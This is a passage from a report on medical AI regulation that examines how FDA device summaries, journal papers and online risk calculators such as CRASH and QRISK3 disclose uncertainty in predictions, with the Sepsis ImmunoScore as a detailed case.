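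The strongest reason for caution is that a regulator could not easily tell whether an interval for a patient's risk was right, because that risk is unobservable. The regulator can check a claimed sensitivity by testing the device on more patients, but to check an interval it would have to examine the method, perhaps by requiring the company to repeat the whole training procedure on resampled data.

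Companies could also narrow their intervals without improving their models, for example by choosing a random forest with shallow trees or by leaving ethnicity out of the predictors. If a model had narrow intervals but was wrong for the hospital using it, doctors might trust it more because a regulator had required the intervals.

No completed trial has shown that doctors make better decisions when they see an interval around a patient's risk, so the evidence on clinicians doesn't support making this display compulsory either. Under FDA's usability advice, a company should test such a display before relying on it.

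These objections apply much less to a requirement to give the information to regulators and publish a summary. A company could submit an instability plot, the typical width of the intervals in each important group, and the share of patients whose treatment would change if the company retrained the model on another sample. Reviewers could compare these results with calibration in new patients, which would expose a model whose intervals were narrow but wrong. FDA could ask for these results by defining "statistical confidence level of predictions" when it finalises its guidance. That would not cover the calculators FDA has chosen not to regulate. For those, adding the request to TRIPOD+AI would be more effective.

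## What authorised devices, published studies and online calculators disclose

No major regulator requires an interval around each patient's predicted risk, so anyone judging how far to trust a model depends on what its maker publishes. For devices sold in the United States, the main public source is the summary that FDA posts after authorisation. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found summaries for 1,227 of the 1,247 AI devices authorised by July 2025. Several research teams have counted what these summaries contain.

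### What device summaries leave out

The FDA had cleared 691 AI devices by July 2023. Their summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of devices and the training sample size for 53.3%. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, extended the count to 903 devices, up to August 2024. Of those summaries, 505 included a clinical performance study, 218 stated that the company had not done one, and 180 gave no information either way.

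*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers only the 168 devices authorised during 2024. The table gives the share of all devices in each count for which the researchers found each performance measure.

| Measure | 691 devices, to July 2023 | 903 devices, to August 2024 | 168 devices, 2024 only |
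|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Specificity | 22% | 19% | 29% |
| AUROC | 6% | 9% | No figure given |

These shares make prediction tools look somewhat worse than they are, because the FDA's list also includes scanners and image-sharpening software, for which sensitivity is not an obvious measure.

At most 32% of the 2024 summaries could have included a confidence interval for sensitivity, because the rest did not report sensitivity. The actual share is unknown. Almarie and colleagues collected confidence intervals where companies provided them, but did not report how often companies did so. There also seems to be no count of summaries that describe the uncertainty of individual patients' results.

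Such a count would now be fairly easy to make. Li and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, read all the summaries, and it agreed with human readers 82% of the time on the number of sites in a company's studies. The share of summaries that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50% between 1995 and 2025. The share with a prospective study, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data, stayed at around 10%. Testing at more hospitals can reveal that a model performs worse at new sites, but not how much the model's predictions depend on the training sample.

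In the largest census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined whether devices help patients. Of all the devices authorised up to 5 December 2025, they linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only three (0.2%) to a trial whose main outcome was a measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

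The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in FDA's summary pages and outcome studies through automated literature searches, which would miss a study that used a different product name. They also excluded trials that mainly measured how quickly patients got treatment. But even ten times as many trials would cover only about 2% of devices. A good outcome trial could justify using a device whose individual predictions are unstable, because the trial measures the benefit across all patients. For nearly all authorised devices, hospitals have neither such a trial nor a published measure of instability.

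### Why the training size matters

An outside reader can estimate a model's instability only by knowing how many patients the developer trained it on, how many of them had the outcome, how many predictors the developer considered, and how well those predictors work. The AUROC gives a fair idea of how well the predictors work. If a typical summary omits the number of training patients, the reader can't infer it from the rest.

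Performance figures such as the AUROC don't show how stable a model is. Two models, one trained on 500 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I and the other on 40,830, had similar AUROCs, although the first was far less stable. A summary that reported the AUROC without the training size would make them look equally good.

The figure of 53.3% may understate how often the training size is missing. The review's abstract refers to a training sample size, but its results refer only to a sample size. The median reported size was 300 people, which would be very small for training the image software that dominates FDA's list but is ordinary for a test set. If some of the reported sizes are for test sets, more than 53.3% of the summaries omitted the number of patients used for training.

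FDA's database of adverse events, which collects reports of problems after a device goes on sale, contains nothing about the size of the training data, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Instability would also be hard to recognise in such reports, because a doctor who treats a patient on the basis of an estimated risk of 0.4 cannot tell that another training sample would have produced 0.1.

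### What FDA knows and the public does not

Information missing from a public summary may still be in the company's confidential application. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that FDA's public list leaves out most of the information that applicants submit. A company could have given the agency its training set size, confidence intervals and a bootstrap analysis without any of them appearing in the summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly note that some of FDA's safety monitoring of devices is not public.

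The counts therefore measure what hospitals, doctors and patients can find out, and are weak evidence about how carefully FDA reviews devices. But a hospital choosing between two products cannot use information that appears only in the confidential files.

Europe publishes less about authorised devices than the United States does. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that the EU requires public summaries only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so most AI devices do not have one. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe also has no dedicated public list of AI devices, which makes a count like the American ones difficult. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* looked for any public information about 14 radiology products authorised in Europe. For most of them, it found nothing about how the company had collected its training data or which patients were in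 it, and four had no published validation results.

### A sepsis score and its public summary

Some American summaries are much more informative. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore assesses whether a hospital patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA authorised the device in April 2024. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the company trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees on 2,366 patients from three hospitals. The model uses up to 22 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results.

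About 22% of the patients in the company's validation study had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86). If sepsis was equally common in the training data, a logistic regression with 22 coefficients would need roughly 850 patients to meet the standard minimum. Prenosis had almost three times as many. But the formula for that minimum does not apply to random forests, which can be much less stable than a regression trained on the same people. The training size makes extreme instability less likely, but an outsider can conclude little else from it.

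The summary also shows that only 12 of the 2,366 patients in the training data were Asian and only 26 were Hispanic. Ethnicity is not one of the model's inputs, so an uncertainty interval would not necessarily be wider for these groups.

A doctor who orders the test sees a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The example screen in the summary shows a score of 92 in the "Very High" category, above a list of the measurements that raised or lowered it. The screen gives no range around the 92. The patient's albumin result was missing, so the software estimated it from other measurements, as it can for 10 of the 22 inputs. The screen shows that albumin was unavailable, but not how much the score might change if the laboratory measured it. The software gives no result if a required input is still missing after three and a half hours, but it does not withhold a score for being too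 uncertain.

According to the summary, doctors should not read a score of 20 as a 20% chance of sepsis. The validation study shows why they need this warning.

| Category | Score | Patients | Share with sepsis | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | 232 | 3.0% | 1.2% to 6.1% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 12.7% | 8.0% to 19.0% |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 36.6% | 30.9% to 42.6% |
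| Very high | 87.2 to 100 | 33 | 69.7% | 51.3% to 84.4% |

Everyone in the top category had a score of at least 87.2, but only 69.7% of them had sepsis, and the upper limit of the interval is below 87.2%. Reading the highest scores as percentages would therefore overstate the risk of sepsis. The evidence is weaker if one counts only patients whose diagnosis all three reviewing doctors agreed on. In that group, 17 of 23 had sepsis, and the interval extends to 89.8%.

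The intervals in the table are performance confidence intervals, and each describes a whole category. The "High" category is so broad that patients with scores of 35 and 80 both get 36.6%, with the same interval. These figures are still more useful to a doctor than the AUROC, because they link what is on the screen to an observed frequency.

The summary also describes the three validation hospitals as independent of the sites used for training and tuning, but its table of sites shows that the company had tuned the model at two of them, on other patients. Those two hospitals supplied 376 of the 746 people in the study. Only the third, in Boston, was an entirely new site. Most summaries are too brief for anyone outside the company and FDA to notice a problem like this.

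In its order authorising a sepsis software device, FDA (2024) requires the labelling of that device and later sepsis products of the same type to state the sample sizes of the development and validation data. Companies must also test how much the output changes when the inputs vary slightly. The order does not require an interval around a patient's score. FDA could include the same sample-size requirement in its orders for other new types of device.

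### What radiologists see

Most authorised AI devices analyse medical images, and many of them never display a probability. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 image-interpretation products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. The most common type, at 59%, was triage software, whose main output is whether to flag a scan as suspicious so that a doctor reads it sooner.

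Yes/no outputs were by far the most common across all 104 products. Some products gave a numerical score, such as a suspicion level from 1 to 10, and about a third as many gave a category such as "high" or "low". McNamara and colleagues also recorded whether each product explained its output, for instance by marking the suspicious area. They did not record whether each product showed uncertainty, so their database can't be used to count the products that do.

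A yes/no flag cannot convey an uncertainty interval, even if the company has calculated one. The FDA's product types may discourage companies from showing more than a flag. The agency limits what a triage product can display, and it treats software that assigns a score as an aid to diagnosis. A company that wanted to show radiologists a probability and a range might therefore have to seek authorisation for a different type of device, with more demanding tests.

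### Published papers

Journal articles could fill in what the summaries omit, but only 39% of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023 had a related peer-reviewed publication. The share was 32% for devices cleared from 2021 onwards and 44% for those cleared earlier, perhaps partly because researchers had had less time to write about the newer devices.

A paper's abstract can omit uncertainty that FDA's summary reports. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report the validation of the Sepsis ImmunoScore in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. Their abstract gives hospital mortality in the top risk category as 18.2%, with no interval. FDA's summary gives the underlying count, six deaths among 33 patients, and an interval from 7.0% to 35.5%.

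Technical papers on medical imaging report uncertainty even less often. In *Confidence Intervals Uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 papers on image segmentation, the outlining of organs or tumours, from a leading 2023 conference. More than half gave no measure of how much performance varied, and only one gave a confidence interval. Engineers write these papers mainly to compare methods, so the result is weak evidence about clinical evaluations of finished products. But it suggests that many people who build medical AI train in a field where papers rarely report intervals.

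All of this concerns intervals around average performance. Uncertainty about individual patients gets even less attention, and Riley and colleagues observe that researchers generally ignore it.

### Online calculators

Of two calculators for patients with traumatic brain injury, CRASH gives a 95% interval with each risk, but IMPACT did not when Riley and colleagues described it in February 2025. IMPACT is also based on regression, so its developers could fairly easily calculate an interval from the covariance matrix. A doctor who compares the two tools' predictions for the same patient gets a rough idea of model uncertainty, which the CRASH interval does not include.

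The website for QRISK3, the cardiovascular risk calculator that British doctors use, has long given a single percentage, along with the risk of a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Adding the usual confidence interval would tell patients little. QRISK models are built from millions of health records, so the interval would be very narrow, but Pate and colleagues showed, for a similar model, that other modelling choices can move a woman's estimated risk far outside it. A patient who saw the narrow interval might reasonably but wrongly conclude that her risk was known almost exactly.
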